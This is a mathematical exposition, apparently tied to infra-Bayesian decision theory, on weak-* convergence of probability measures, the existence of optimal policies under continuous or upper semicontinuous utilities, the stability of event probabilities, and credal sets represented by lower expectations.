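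To obtain ΔX, we take V = C(X) and keep the functionals in the unit ball that satisfy L(1) = 1. These functionals are automatically positive, and the condition defines a closed set. By the Riesz–Markov theorem, these functionals are exactly the expectations under probability measures.

This argument also works for compact Hausdorff spaces without a metric. Compactness then means that any family of open sets covering the space has a finite subfamily that also covers it, but a sequence need not have a convergent subsequence. When X is a compact metric space, C(X) is separable, and the diagonal argument produces a convergent subsequence directly. Pain remarks that this argument proves the Banach–Alaoglu theorem in the special case of C(X).

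We need both assumptions, that the set of functionals is bounded and that X is compact. The measures nμ have no convergent subsequence because their total masses grow without bound. The point masses at 1, 2, 3, … on the natural numbers, which are not compact, also have no convergent subsequence, because their probability eventually leaves every finite set. On noncompact spaces we need an extra condition on the measures, called tightness, which excludes such sequences.

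### When sequences are enough

In ΔX we can work with sequences because a metric produces the weak-* topology. One such metric is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance,

W(μ, ν) = the largest value of |μ(f) − ν(f)| over all 1-Lipschitz functions f,

which many authors call the Wasserstein distance. The distance between the point masses at x and y is d(x, y).

W induces the weak-* topology. For any ε > 0, there are finitely many 1-Lipschitz functions such that every 1-Lipschitz function is within ε of one of them, up to an additive constant. If μ and ν nearly agree on these finitely many functions, then W(μ, ν) is small. Conversely, Lipschitz functions are dense in C(X), so if W(μ, ν) is small enough, μ and ν nearly agree on any given finite set of continuous functions.

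Pain also describes the Lévy–Prokhorov metric, which allows an error in position as well as in probability. It is the greatest lower bound of the numbers ε > 0 for which every event B satisfies

μ(B) ≤ ν(the set of points within distance ε of B) + ε.

The point masses at x and y are then d(x, y) or 1 apart, whichever is smaller.

On the space of all finite signed measures, no metric produces the weak-* topology if X is infinite. The history space shows why. Let σₙ be the point mass at the history whose only 1 is at step n, minus the point mass at 000…. These signed measures converge weak-* to 0. Let S be the set of all combinations

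σₘ + mσₙ with 1 ≤ m < n.

Every weak-* neighbourhood of 0 contains a member of S. We first choose m so that σₘ lies in the neighbourhood, then choose n large enough that σₘ + mσₙ does too.

But no sequence in S converges to 0. If m stays bounded along a sequence, some value of m occurs infinitely often. Among these terms, either a single non-zero member of S repeats infinitely often, or n grows along a subsequence whose limit is σₘ, which is not 0. If m is unbounded, m and n both increase along some subsequence. Let f(h) = 1/√m if the first 1 in h occurs at the value of n paired with m in this subsequence, and let f(h) = 0 for every other history. This function is continuous, but its integral under σₘ + mσₙ is at least √m, which grows without bound.

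If the topology came from a metric, we could choose, for each k, a member of S within distance 1/k of 0, and this sequence would converge to 0. Lyons states that the weak-* topology on the dual of a separable space is metrizable, but this is true only on bounded subsets of the dual. His argument uses the claim for the unit ball, where it is correct.

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance can also disagree with weak-* convergence on signed measures. Under nσₙ, the integral of any 1-Lipschitz function is at most nγⁿ in absolute value, so these measures converge to 0 in that distance. For γ = 0.9 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.0027. Yet the continuous function from the earlier example, which equals 1/√(t + 1) when the first 1 occurs at step t, has an integral of about 9.95 under the same measure. The original development of infra-Bayesianism, which uses signed measures, first defined closeness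 by this distance but later replaced that definition with weak convergence.

### Attaining a maximum

Let K be a non-empty closed subset of ΔX, and let u be a continuous utility on X. Then some measure in K has the largest expected utility.

For the proof, let s be the least upper bound of μ(u) over K, and choose measures μₙ in K with μₙ(u) → s. By compactness, a subsequence converges weak-* to some μ, which belongs to K because K is closed. Since u is continuous, μₙ(u) → μ(u) along the subsequence, so μ(u) = s.

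The theorem requires K to be closed. Let K be the set of probability measures on [0,1] that give the point 0 probability 0, and let u(x) = 1 − x. The point masses at 1/n belong to K, and their expected utilities approach 1, but their limit is the point mass at 0, which does not belong to K. No measure in K has expected utility 1, so K has no best choice.

The proof does not use the linearity of expected utility, so it applies to any continuous function F on K. For example, the variance μ(x²) − μ(x)² of a belief μ on the unit interval is continuous in μ. Its maximum over all beliefs is ¼, attained when 0 and 1 each have probability ½.

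Continuity is more than we need. It is enough for F to be upper semicontinuous, meaning that

F(μ) ≥ limsup F(μₙ) whenever μₙ converges to μ.

The value of F may jump up at a limit but not down. If F(μₙ) → s and a subsequence converges to μ, then F(μ) ≥ s, and F(μ) cannot exceed s because μ is in K. To guarantee a minimum, we need the opposite condition, lower semicontinuity.

The probability of a closed event is upper semicontinuous, by the portmanteau theorem. Among the measures in K, there is therefore one that gives the largest probability to the event that no 1 ever occurs. More generally, if a bounded utility u is the limit of a decreasing sequence of continuous functions u_k, then

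limsup μₙ(u) ≤ lim μₙ(u_k) = μ(u_k) for every k.

The right-hand side converges to μ(u) as k grows, so expected utility is upper semicontinuous.

The greatest lower bound of a family of continuous functions is also upper semicontinuous, provided it is finite. If F is the greatest lower bound of the functions Fᵢ and μₙ → μ, then limsup F(μₙ) ≤ Fᵢ(μ) for every i, so limsup F(μₙ) ≤ F(μ). Worst-case evaluations over a set of measures have this form, so the same method can prove that optimal policies exist for them.

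### The existence of an optimal policy

For an agent, K consists of the measures on histories that its available policies can produce. Suppose the agent takes one of finitely many actions at each step and then receives one of finitely many observations, so a history is now a sequence of action–observation pairs. A policy assigns a probability to each action after each finite history, and the environment assigns a probability to each observation after each finite history and action.

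Since there are only countably many finite histories, the diagonal argument shows that every sequence of policies has a subsequence along which all these action probabilities converge. The limits also form a policy, because the probabilities of finitely many actions still add up to 1. The probability of any prefix is a finite product of action and observation probabilities, so it converges too. The corresponding measures on histories therefore converge weak-*, so K is closed and every continuous utility has a best policy.

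The *Proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* reaches this conclusion for discounted losses by cutting the sum off after finitely many steps. The *Proof section to an introduction to credal sets*, another companion to the infra-Bayesian tutorials, instead compares policies that agree up to a time T. For every 1-Lipschitz utility, the expected values under the measures these policies produce differ by at most γᵀ. With γ = 0.9, following a best policy for 44 steps and then acting arbitrarily loses at most 0.01 in expected utility.

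There is always a best policy that is deterministic. If we draw the action for every finite history in advance, a randomised policy becomes a random choice among deterministic policies. Its expected utility is an average of theirs, so it cannot exceed the best of them. A best deterministic policy exists because a limit of deterministic policies is deterministic.

### A button that is always better to press later

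Suppose a button pays 1 − 2⁻ᵗ if an agent first presses it at step t, and never pressing it pays 0. The payoff is ½ at step 1, ¾ at step 2 and about 0.999 at step 10. The least upper bound is 1, but no policy attains it. Randomising the time does not help, since the expected payoff is an average of numbers below 1.

To find where the existence proof fails, write 0 for waiting and 1 for pressing, and let μₙ be the point mass at the history whose only 1 is at step n. The expected payoff under μₙ is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which converges to 1. The measures converge weak-* to the point mass at 000…, the history in which the agent never presses. ΔX is compact and K is closed, as the proof requires, and the limit corresponds to an available policy, but its expected payoff is 0 rather than 1.

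The proof fails at its last step because the payoff is discontinuous at 000… . Histories arbitrarily close to 000… have payoffs close to 1, but 000… itself has payoff 0. The payoff is continuous everywhere else, since a history that contains a 1 has the same payoff as all histories that share its symbols up to the first 1, so this one discontinuity is enough to rule out a best policy.

At each step, waiting one more step and then pressing earns a higher reward than pressing now. An agent that always waits for this reason never presses and receives 0. This is a version of the procrastination paradox. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a related 1983 puzzle by John L. Pollock about when to drink a bottle of wine that improves forever.

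If we change the payoff for never pressing to 1, the utility becomes continuous and never pressing is the best policy. With any payoff below 1, there is no maximum. We could instead forbid policies under which the agent might never press. The payoff for never pressing would then be irrelevant, so we could set it to 1, but the set of permitted measures would no longer be closed. Requiring the agent to press by some step T keeps the set closed and the utility continuous on it, and the best policy is to press at step T, for a payoff of 1 − 2⁻ᵀ. Without a deadline, the agent can get within any ε > 0 of the upper bound. For example, pressing at step 10 is enough for ε = 0.001.

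Discounting restores the maximum even without a deadline. If a payoff at step t counts for γᵗ of its value, pressing at step t has utility γᵗ(1 − 2⁻ᵗ), which converges to 0, the utility of never pressing. For γ = 0.9, it is best to press at step 3, with a utility of 0.638. The best step is 6 for γ = 0.99 and 9 for γ = 0.999, and it grows without bound as γ approaches 1. But discounting works only if it shrinks the payoffs faster than they grow. If the button pays γ⁻ᵗ(1 − 2⁻ᵗ), the discounted utility is again 1 − 2⁻ᵗ, and there is no best policy.

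A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* suggests that a continuous utility would probably make it possible to prove optimality, but asks whether a wonderful civilisation that lasts t steps could ever be almost as good as one that lasts forever. Suppose that lasting forever is better by some fixed amount than lasting any finite time. The utility then jumps up at the limit, so it is discontinuous. If it is also bounded and depends only on how long the civilisation lasts, it is upper semicontinuous, and a best policy still exists.

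## Deciding which utilities and events a belief can evaluate

A probability measure on X gives an expected value to every bounded Borel function, continuous or not. But an agent's belief is usually only approximate, so it also matters whether a slightly different belief would change the expected value much. For a continuous utility, it never would. For an event or a discontinuous utility, whether it would depends on the belief, and sometimes only a one-sided bound holds.

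### Linear functionals on measures

Let V be a linear functional on the finite signed measures on X that is continuous in the weak-* topology. Then there is exactly one continuous function u with

V(μ) = μ(u) for every μ,

and it is u(x) = V(δₓ), where δₓ is the point mass at x.

For the proof, note that V(0) = 0, so continuity gives a basic neighbourhood of the zero measure on which |V| < 1. In other words, there are continuous functions f₁, …, f_k and an ε > 0 such that |V(μ)| < 1 whenever |μ(fᵢ)| < ε for every i. Suppose μ(fᵢ) = 0 for every i. Then every multiple tμ lies in the neighbourhood, so |t|·|V(μ)| < 1 for all t, and V(μ) = 0. It follows that V takes the same value on any two measures that agree on f₁, …, f_k. So V(μ) depends only on the k numbers μ(fᵢ), and the dependence is linear:

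V(μ) = c₁μ(f₁) + … + c_kμ(f_k) = μ(c₁f₁ + … + c_kf_k).

The function in the last bracket is u. Taking μ = δₓ gives u(x) = V(δₓ), which leaves no other choice.

A more direct argument works for beliefs, which are probability measures. Suppose V is defined only on ΔX, is weak-* continuous, and respects mixtures, so that V(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = pV(μ) + (1 − p)V(ν). Again let u(x) = V(δₓ). If xₙ converges to x, then the point masses at xₙ converge to δₓ, so u is continuous. The mixture rule gives V(μ) = μ(u) for every finite mixture of point masses. Any other μ is a limit of such mixtures, since we can cut X into finitely many pieces of diameter at most 1/n and move the probability of each piece to one of its points. Both V(μ) and μ(u) are continuous in μ, so they are equal for every μ in ΔX.

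If u is discontinuous, then expected utility is discontinuous at some belief. Suppose xₙ converges to x but u(xₙ) does not converge to u(x). Then the point masses at xₙ converge to the point mass at x, but their expected utilities, u(xₙ), do not converge to u(x). Expected utility, which is linear in the belief, is therefore also continuous in it exactly when u is continuous.

Under the Riesz–Markov duality, measures are the continuous linear functionals on C(X) and, conversely, continuous functions are the weak-* continuous linear functionals on measures. Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine need the converse in *On Concave Functions over Lotteries* (2023) to apply the separating hyperplane theorem to probability measures. The theorem separates a point from a closed convex set by a continuous linear functional, which the duality identifies as a continuous utility.

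### The case for continuous utilities

Infra-Bayesianism defines a belief by the values it gives to continuous functions. One reason for requiring continuity is stability. Another is that a continuous utility always has a best policy when the available policies form a compact set. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) require continuity for this second reason in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which generalises AIXI to utilities other than sums of rewards. AIXI is an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture of all environments that a computer can approximate from below. In their definition, a utility u is continuous if, for every history h, the lowest and highest utilities still possible after the first n symbols of h both converge to u(h) as n grows.

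Some of AIXI's hypotheses allow a history to stop after finitely many steps, which Wyeth and Hutter discuss as a possible chance of death. Continuity then has to cover finite histories too. A utility that is 0 for dying at any time and 1 for living forever is discontinuous, because the finite histories 0, 00, 000, … all have utility 0 but converge to 000…, which has utility 1.

A further reason is that every computable utility is continuous. A program that evaluates u(h) to within ε must produce its answer after reading finitely many symbols of h, so it gives the same answer for every history that begins with those symbols. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) connect this to learning in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. They call an objective PAC-learnable if an algorithm can find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of optimal, using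 a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

Every continuous objective is PAC-learnable. For some H, the first H symbols nearly determine the objective's value, so we can replace the objective with one that reads only those symbols and fills in the rest with a fixed repeating pattern. Learning algorithms with the required guarantee already exist for finite-horizon problems like this one. If the replacement is within ε/3 of the original everywhere and the algorithm comes within ε/3 of the best value for the replacement, the total loss is at most ε. Continuity is sufficient for PAC-learnability but not necessary.

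### Testing an event

The indicator of an event A is discontinuous exactly at the boundary points of A. By the portmanteau theorem, if μ(∂A) = 0, then the probability of A is stable at μ, meaning that μₙ(A) converges to μ(A) whenever μₙ converges to μ.

The converse is also true. Suppose μ(∂A) > 0, and let B be the part of the boundary that lies inside A. If B has positive probability, we can cut it into pieces of diameter at most 1/n and move the probability of each piece to a point outside A within distance 1/n of the piece. Such points exist because every point of B is a limit of points outside A. The resulting measures μₙ converge to μ, but μₙ(A) = μ(A) − μ(B) for every n. Otherwise, the part of the boundary outside A has positive probability, and we can move that probability into A in the same way.

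This gives a procedure for deciding what a belief μ can tell us about A:

1. If A is both open and closed, its indicator is continuous. Its probability is the value L(1_A) of the expectation functional, and it is stable at every belief.
2. Otherwise, find the boundary. If it has probability 0 under μ, the probability of A is stable at μ, though perhaps not at other beliefs.
3. If the boundary has positive probability and A is closed, sufficiently close beliefs give A at most μ(A) + ε, but they may give it much less. If A is open, they give it at least μ(A) − ε, but may give it much more.
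4. If A is neither open nor closed, its probability is unstable at μ. The remaining bounds come from the probabilities of its interior and its closure.

On the history space, the events that are both open and closed are those that depend on finitely many symbols, since their indicators are uniformly continuous. The table shows the procedure applied to the fair-coin measure.

| Event | Open or closed | Boundary | Probability |
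|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two of the first five symbols are 1 | Both | Empty | 0.3125, stable |
| A 1 occurs at some time | Open | The history 000… | 1, stable |
| Two 1s never occur in a row | Closed | The event itself | 0, stable |
| A 1 occurs infinitely often | Neither | Every history | 1, unstable |

The last event has empty interior and its closure is the whole space, so the bounds are 0 and 1, which every probability satisfies.

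Similarly, the expected value of a bounded Borel utility u is stable at μ if μ gives probability 0 to the set of points where u is discontinuous. To see this on the history space, let u⁺(h) and u⁻(h) be the limits, as n grows, of the highest and lowest utilities still possible after the first n symbols of h. Then u⁺ is upper semicontinuous, u⁻ is lower semicontinuous, and they agree wherever u is continuous. If μₙ converges to μ, all limits of μₙ(u) lie between μ(u⁻) and μ(u⁺), which are equal because u⁻ and u⁺ differ only on a set of probability 0 under μ. For instance, the expected payoff of the button that is always better to press later is stable at any belief that gives probability 0 to never pressing it.

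### The catastrophe never happens

Let a 1 now stand for a catastrophe. The event that the catastrophe never happens contains only the history 000…, so it is closed. Let μₙ be the belief that the catastrophe will certainly happen at step n and at no other time. Every μₙ gives this event probability 0, but the measures μₙ converge weak-* to the point mass at 000…, which gives the event probability 1.

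A small constant risk has the same effect. Suppose the catastrophe happens at each step with probability p, independently of the past. For every p > 0, it eventually happens with probability 1, but as p shrinks to 0, the belief converges to certainty that it never happens. The probability of avoiding it for the first T steps is (1 − p)ᵀ, which is continuous in p. For p = 0.001, this probability is 0.905 when T = 100 and 0.368 when T = 1,000.

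A small error in an agent's belief can make the agent greatly understate the probability of the catastrophe, but not greatly overstate it. If the belief gives the catastrophe probability 0.1, all sufficiently close beliefs give it at least 0.099. If the belief gives it probability 0, there are arbitrarily close beliefs that give it probability 1, so the agent can miss a catastrophe that is certain to happen.

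In computer science, an event is a safety property if every history outside it has a finite prefix that already rules the event out. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, recall that the safety properties are exactly the closed sets. They also turn a safety property into a continuous utility by making late violations count less. A history in the event scores 1, and any other history scores 1 − γᵏ, where k is the length of its shortest prefix that rules the event out. Their printed formula, for γ = ½, has 2⁻ᵏ in place of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. That must be a slip, because late violations would then score nearly 0 while histories arbitrarily close to them score 1.

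With the corrected score, the belief that the catastrophe happens at step 9 has value 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.999. The values of the beliefs μₙ converge to 1, the value of their limit.

### Extending a belief to discontinuous functions

The expected values of continuous functions determine a probability measure μ, and therefore the expected value of every bounded Borel function. Integration against μ is the only positive linear extension to bounded Borel functions that preserves pointwise limits of uniformly bounded sequences. Any such extension assigns countably additive probabilities to events, and these must equal those given by μ by the uniqueness part of the Riesz–Markov theorem.

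Without the condition on limits, other extensions exist. Let hₙ be the history whose only 1 is at step n. A nonprincipal ultrafilter on the natural numbers gives a consistent, linear way to choose a limit for every bounded sequence, even one that does not converge. If we assign to f the chosen limit of f(hₙ), every continuous f gets the value f(000…), just as under the point mass at 000…. But the event that a 1 occurs at some time gets the value 1 instead of 0. The probabilities in this extension are finitely but not countably additive.

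Integrating against μ uniquely extends the belief from continuous functions to Borel functions. For a fixed discontinuous Borel function u, the map μ ↦ μ(u) is well defined and linear, but it is weak-* discontinuous at some beliefs.

For concave functionals, the values on continuous functions may not even determine the values on discontinuous ones. Suppose a cautious agent values each function at the infimum of its expected values over a set of measures. The agent knows that a catastrophe will happen but not when, so its set could consist of the point masses at h₀, h₁, h₂, …. Adding the point mass at 000… doesn't change the value of any continuous f, because f(hₙ) converges to f(000…), but it lowers the value of the event that a catastrophe occurs from 1 to 0.

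Extending infra-Bayesian functionals to all bounded measurable functions would allow an agent to update on any measurable event, but the corresponding sets would then have to include finitely additive measures, such as the one defined by the ultrafilter. A later development of infra-Bayesianism keeps to continuous functions because this extension was expected to cause technical difficulties throughout. Instead of conditioning on an arbitrary event, the agent updates on a continuous likelihood function ℓ with values between 0 and 1.

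Such an update still allows some discontinuities. It evaluates ℓf + (1 − ℓ)g, where f is the utility if the observation occurs and g is a continuous utility otherwise. Only this combination has to be continuous, so f may be discontinuous where ℓ is 0. For example, let ℓ(h) = γᵗ if the first 1 in h occurs at step t, and ℓ(000…) = 0. Let f be 1 if t is even and 0 if t is odd. No value at 000… makes f continuous there, but ℓf is continuous because γᵗ converges to 0.

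### Long-run averages and other discontinuous goals

Requiring utilities to be continuous excludes some goals that people actually have. The long-run average reward is discontinuous at every history, since two histories can agree for a million steps and still have long-run averages of 0 and 1. Boker and colleagues give the example of a server's average response time, which could still take any non-negative value after any finite period of observation. Many requirements in linear temporal logic, a language for stating what must always or eventually happen, are also discontinuous.

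Yang and colleagues cite their earlier proof that such objectives are not PAC-learnable in general. The constant-risk example suggests why. An action with no risk and an action with risk p per step differ by 1 in the probability of avoiding catastrophe forever, but telling them apart takes on the order of 1/p trials. Without a lower bound on p, the agent cannot know in advance how many trials it will need.

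In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, abramdemski (2020) argues that requiring utility to be computable is too restrictive, because it rules out caring whether a button is ever pressed. The post instead assigns values directly to events, through conditional expected utilities, without requiring a computable utility on complete histories. In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy replies that discontinuous utilities may have no optimal policy and calls them "strange and poorly motivated". abramdemski answers that a theory of rational preferences should not exclude human ones, and that an agent without an optimal policy could aim for a bounded loss instead.

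Kosoy also doubts that the alternative avoids the computational problem. Suppose the button is pressed at step n if a randomly chosen computer program halts after exactly n steps. The probability of every finite prefix is computable, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is the halting probability (Chaitin's constant), which is not computable. Because the event is open, the agent can compute lower bounds that converge to its probability, but it cannot compute how far each bound is from that probability.

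One way to answer the objection is to use discounted utilities and let γ approach 1. If the average reward along a history converges, the discounted utility converges to the same number. For example, a history of 1,000 zeros followed by ones forever has an average of 1, and its discounted utility γ¹⁰⁰⁰ is 0.00004 for γ = 0.99, 0.368 for γ = 0.999 and 0.905 for γ = 0.9999. The expected values also converge, by dominated convergence, provided the belief stays fixed and the averages converge with probability 1.

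The order of the limits matters if the belief can vary. With a risk of p per step, the discounted safety score has expected value

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γp).

For p = 0.001, this is 0.991 for γ = 0.9, 0.500 for γ = 0.999 and 0.0099 for γ = 0.99999. The value converges to 0 if γ approaches 1 first, and to 1 if p approaches 0 first. Yang and colleagues find a similar gap in several reinforcement-learning methods for temporal logic, which replace the logical requirement with a discounted objective. That objective is PAC-learnable for each choice of discount factors, but the methods guarantee the best policy for the original requirement only in a limit that no actual choice of discount factors reaches.

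Another reply is to require only upper semicontinuity, which still guarantees a best policy. Boker and colleagues characterise upper semicontinuous utilities as those for which, whenever a claim of the form u(h) ≥ v is false, some finite prefix of h refutes it. A server's minimum response time has this property, while its maximum response time has the corresponding property for claims of the form u(h) ≤ v. Utilities with both properties are exactly the continuous ones. But upper semicontinuity does not restore stability or learnability, and it does not cover long-run averages.

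We can also approximate the indicator of a discontinuous event by continuous functions. For a fixed belief, the probability of no catastrophe in the first T steps decreases to the probability that it never happens as T grows, so a large enough T gives any desired accuracy. No single T works for all beliefs, since a belief can assign probability 1 to the catastrophe first happening at step T + 1. An agent that maximises the approximation is indifferent to that catastrophe. Choosing T or γ is therefore partly a choice of what the agent should care about, and the objection still applies for anyone who cares about the whole future equally.

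### Concave valuations of lotteries

An agent might value a belief μ at the lowest of several expected utilities, which makes the valuation V(μ) concave in μ. Corrao and colleagues show that the converse is false. Even for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, a concave, continuous V need not be a minimum of expected values of continuous utilities. They also correct papers by Machina (1984) and Maccheroni (2002) that rely on versions of the converse.

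Entropy gives a simple counterexample with two outcomes. If the second outcome has probability p, let

V(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

with V(0) = V(1) = 0. An expected utility is a straight line a + bp. To attain the minimum at p = 0, it would need a = 0 and bp ≥ V(p) for every p. But V(p)/p is at least −ln p, which grows without bound as p approaches 0, so no such line exists. The tangent at p = 0.01 comes close, with value 0.01005 at p = 0 and slope 4.6. The tangent at p = 0.0001 has value 0.0001 there and slope 9.2. V(0) is thus the greatest lower bound of the tangents' values, but none of them attains it.

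Maccheroni's claim has an extra condition: mixing two lotteries with the best outcome, in the same proportion, must preserve the preference between them. The main counterexample in Corrao and colleagues satisfies this condition too. Let p and q be the probabilities of the two worse of three outcomes. Up to a positive factor, their valuation is

V(p, q) = √(2pq) − p − q.

V is continuous and concave, and V(λp, λq) = λV(p, q), which gives the extra condition. The indifference curves are arcs of circles tangent to both axes, so the paper compares the picture to a snow cone.

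Suppose an expected utility a + bp + cq equals V at a lottery with 0 < p < 1 and q = 0, and is nowhere below V. If we increase q slightly and keep p fixed, V rises by √(2pq) − q and the expected utility changes by cq. Hence c ≥ √(2p/q) − 1 for all small q > 0. This bound grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no finite c is large enough. For p = 0.2, c must be at least 62 when q = 0.0001 and at least 631 when q = 0.000001.

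The correct statement uses a greatest lower bound instead of a minimum. V has such a representation exactly when it is concave and upper semicontinuous. The proof of the harder direction starts with a number v slightly above V(μ). The pairs (ν, t) with t ≤ V(ν) form a closed convex set that does not contain (μ, v). The separating hyperplane theorem and the dual of the space of measures then give a continuous utility w with μ(w) ≤ v and ν(w) > V(ν) for every ν. Letting v approach V(μ) gives the result.

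The minimum can fail to exist because the utilities w may become steeper and steeper as v approaches V(μ). If we instead fix a continuous utility and minimise over a closed set of probability measures, compactness of ΔX guarantees a minimum. With finitely many outcomes, a bound on the slopes of V also guarantees a minimum over utilities. The tangents at nearby interior lotteries then have a convergent subsequence, whose limit touches V at the boundary.

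## Representing a set of beliefs by its lower expectation

An agent may know that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5 but have no reason to favour any value in this range. We can represent its belief by the set of all probability measures that fit what it knows. A credal set is a non-empty subset K of ΔX that is closed in the weak-* topology and convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its members. The lower expectation of a continuous function f is

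L_K(f) = the smallest value of μ(f) over all μ in K.

A smallest value exists because K is compact and μ(f) is continuous in μ. The largest value, the upper expectation of f, equals −L_K(−f), so the lower expectations of all continuous functions determine the upper ones. The lower expectations also determine the credal set, by a theorem that extends the Riesz–Markov correspondence from single measures to sets.

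### A coin with an uncertain bias

Let p be the probability of heads, with 0.3 ≤ p ≤ 0.5. A bet that pays h on heads and t on tails has expected value t + p(h − t). This is a straight line in p, so its smallest value is at one end of the range:

L(h, t) = 0.3h + 0.7t if h ≥ t, and 0.5h + 0.5t if h < t.

A bet that pays 1 on heads has lower expectation 0.3, and a bet that pays 1 on tails has lower expectation 0.5. Together the two bets pay 1 for certain, but their lower expectations add up to only 0.8, because the worst case for the first bet is p = 0.3, the worst case for the second is p = 0.5, and p cannot have both values. The difference of 0.2 is the width of the range of p.

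If the agent considers only the values 0.3 and 0.5 possible, every bet has the same lower expectation as before. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) notes that, in general, a set of measures and its convex hull have the same lower and upper expectations. The expected value of f under a mixture lies between its expected values under the measures being mixed, so adding mixtures never lowers the minimum.

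The philosopher Isaac Levi, who introduced credal sets as a model of belief in the 1970s, gave a separate argument for convexity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise probability summarises it, someone torn between two measures should not rule out any potential resolution of the conflict, and the mixtures are such resolutions. The appendix describes his reasons for this last claim as unclear, and notes that a mixture can destroy an independence on which both measures agree. Suppose we toss the coin twice, independently, with p = 0.3 or p = 0.5. Two heads have probability 0.09 or 0.25. Under the equal mixture, each toss lands heads with probability 0.4, but two heads have probability 0.17, not the 0.16 that independence would require. Adding the mixtures does not change the lower expectation, so the lower expectation cannot express that the tosses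 are independent.

### Four properties of lower expectations

Every lower expectation L has the following properties, for all continuous functions f and g:

1. It is monotone: if f ≤ g everywhere, then L(f) ≤ L(g).
2. It is superadditive: L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).
3. It is positively homogeneous: L(cf) = cL(f) for every number c ≥ 0.
4. It adds constants: L(f + c) = L(f) + c for every number c.

To prove superadditivity, let μ be a measure in K that minimises μ(f + g). Then L(f + g) = μ(f) + μ(g) ≥ L(f) + L(g). The other three properties hold for each μ in K, and taking the minimum preserves them.

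Peter Walley, whose 1991 book gave imprecise probability its name and much of its theory, interpreted f as an uncertain payment and L(f) as the least upper bound of the prices that the agent is willing to pay for it. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* sets out this interpretation in detail. Monotonicity means that if one payment is never smaller than another, the agent will pay at least as much for it. Superadditivity means that the agent will pay at least as much for a bundle as it would in total for the parts, since it could buy them one by one. Homogeneity means that the price is proportional to the stake, which is reasonable only if the stakes are small enough for utility to be linear in money. A guaranteed extra payment of c raises the price by exactly c. The upper expectation is the greatest lower bound of the prices at which the agent would sell.

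Miranda gives an example with a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. Another pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. Suppose the contestant would pay 5,000 for the first prize and 5,500 for the second. By superadditivity he should be willing to pay 10,500 for both, but together they never pay more than 10,000, so he loses at least 500 whatever the colour.

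Now suppose he would pay 5,000 for the first prize and would sell the second for no less than 6,000. These prices do not lead to a certain loss, but they are inconsistent, because the second prize never pays more than 10,000 minus what the first pays, so its upper expectation is at most 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000.

Walley lists three conditions, superadditivity, positive homogeneity and L(f) ≥ min f, which imply the other properties. If f ≤ g, then L(g) ≥ L(f) + L(g − f) ≥ L(f). For a constant c, L(c) ≥ c and L(c) ≤ −L(−c) ≤ c, so L(c) = c. Superadditivity then gives L(f + c) ≥ L(f) + c and L(f) ≥ L(f + c) − c, so L(f + c) = L(f) + c.

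The fourth property extends from constants to any function g that has the same expected value under every measure in K. Peng (2010), in *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty*, describes a box of 100 white, black and yellow balls. It holds equal numbers of white and black balls, between 20 and 25 of each. A bet that pays 1 on white and costs 1 on black has expected value 0 for every possible composition of the box, so adding it to another bet leaves that bet's lower expectation unchanged.

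### The correspondence

On a compact metric space X, the map from K to L_K is a one-to-one correspondence between the credal sets and the functionals on C(X) with the four properties. To recover the credal set from L, we take

K = the set of all μ in ΔX with μ(f) ≥ L(f) for every continuous f.

The first part of the proof shows that this formula recovers K from L_K. Every member of K satisfies the inequalities, so we need only show that any measure ν outside K violates one of them.

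Since K is closed, some basic neighbourhood of ν contains no member of K. Let f₁, …, f_k be its test functions, and map each measure μ to the point (μ(f₁), …, μ(f_k)) of k-dimensional space. The image of K is compact and convex, and it does not contain the image v of ν. Let w be the point of the image of K closest to v, and let c₁, …, c_k be the coordinates of w − v. The plane through w perpendicular to w − v has v strictly on one side and the image of K on the other side or on the plane itself. For the continuous function f = c₁f₁ + … + c_kf_k, this means that

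ν(f) < μ(f) for every μ in K, with a gap of at least |w − v|².

Hence ν(f) < L_K(f). This is the Hahn–Banach separation theorem for the weak-* topology. It reduces to the finite-dimensional case because a basic weak-* neighbourhood is defined by finitely many continuous functions.

For the other part, let L be any functional with the four properties, and define K by the formula. Each inequality μ(f) ≥ L(f) defines a closed convex set of measures, so K is closed and convex. For each function f₀, we must find a measure μ in K with μ(f₀) = L(f₀). Finding one also shows that K is not empty.

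We construct μ as a linear functional ℓ with ℓ ≥ L. We first define ℓ on the multiples of f₀ by ℓ(tf₀) = tL(f₀). For t ≥ 0, this equals L(tf₀). For t = −1, superadditivity gives L(f₀) + L(−f₀) ≤ L(0) = 0, so L(−f₀) ≤ −L(f₀) = ℓ(−f₀). The other negative values of t follow by scaling.

Suppose we have defined ℓ on a linear space M of functions, with ℓ ≥ L there, and we want to include another function g. We need a number a to serve as ℓ(g), such that for all m and m′ in M

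L(m + g) − ℓ(m) ≤ a ≤ ℓ(m′) − L(m′ − g).

Such a number exists because L(m + g) + L(m′ − g) ≤ L(m + m′) ≤ ℓ(m) + ℓ(m′). We can thus add the members of a countable dense set to the domain of ℓ one at a time. Since ℓ(f) ≥ L(f) ≥ −‖f‖, and the same holds for −f, |ℓ(f)| ≤ ‖f‖. So ℓ extends by continuity to all of C(X), and the extension still satisfies ℓ ≥ L.

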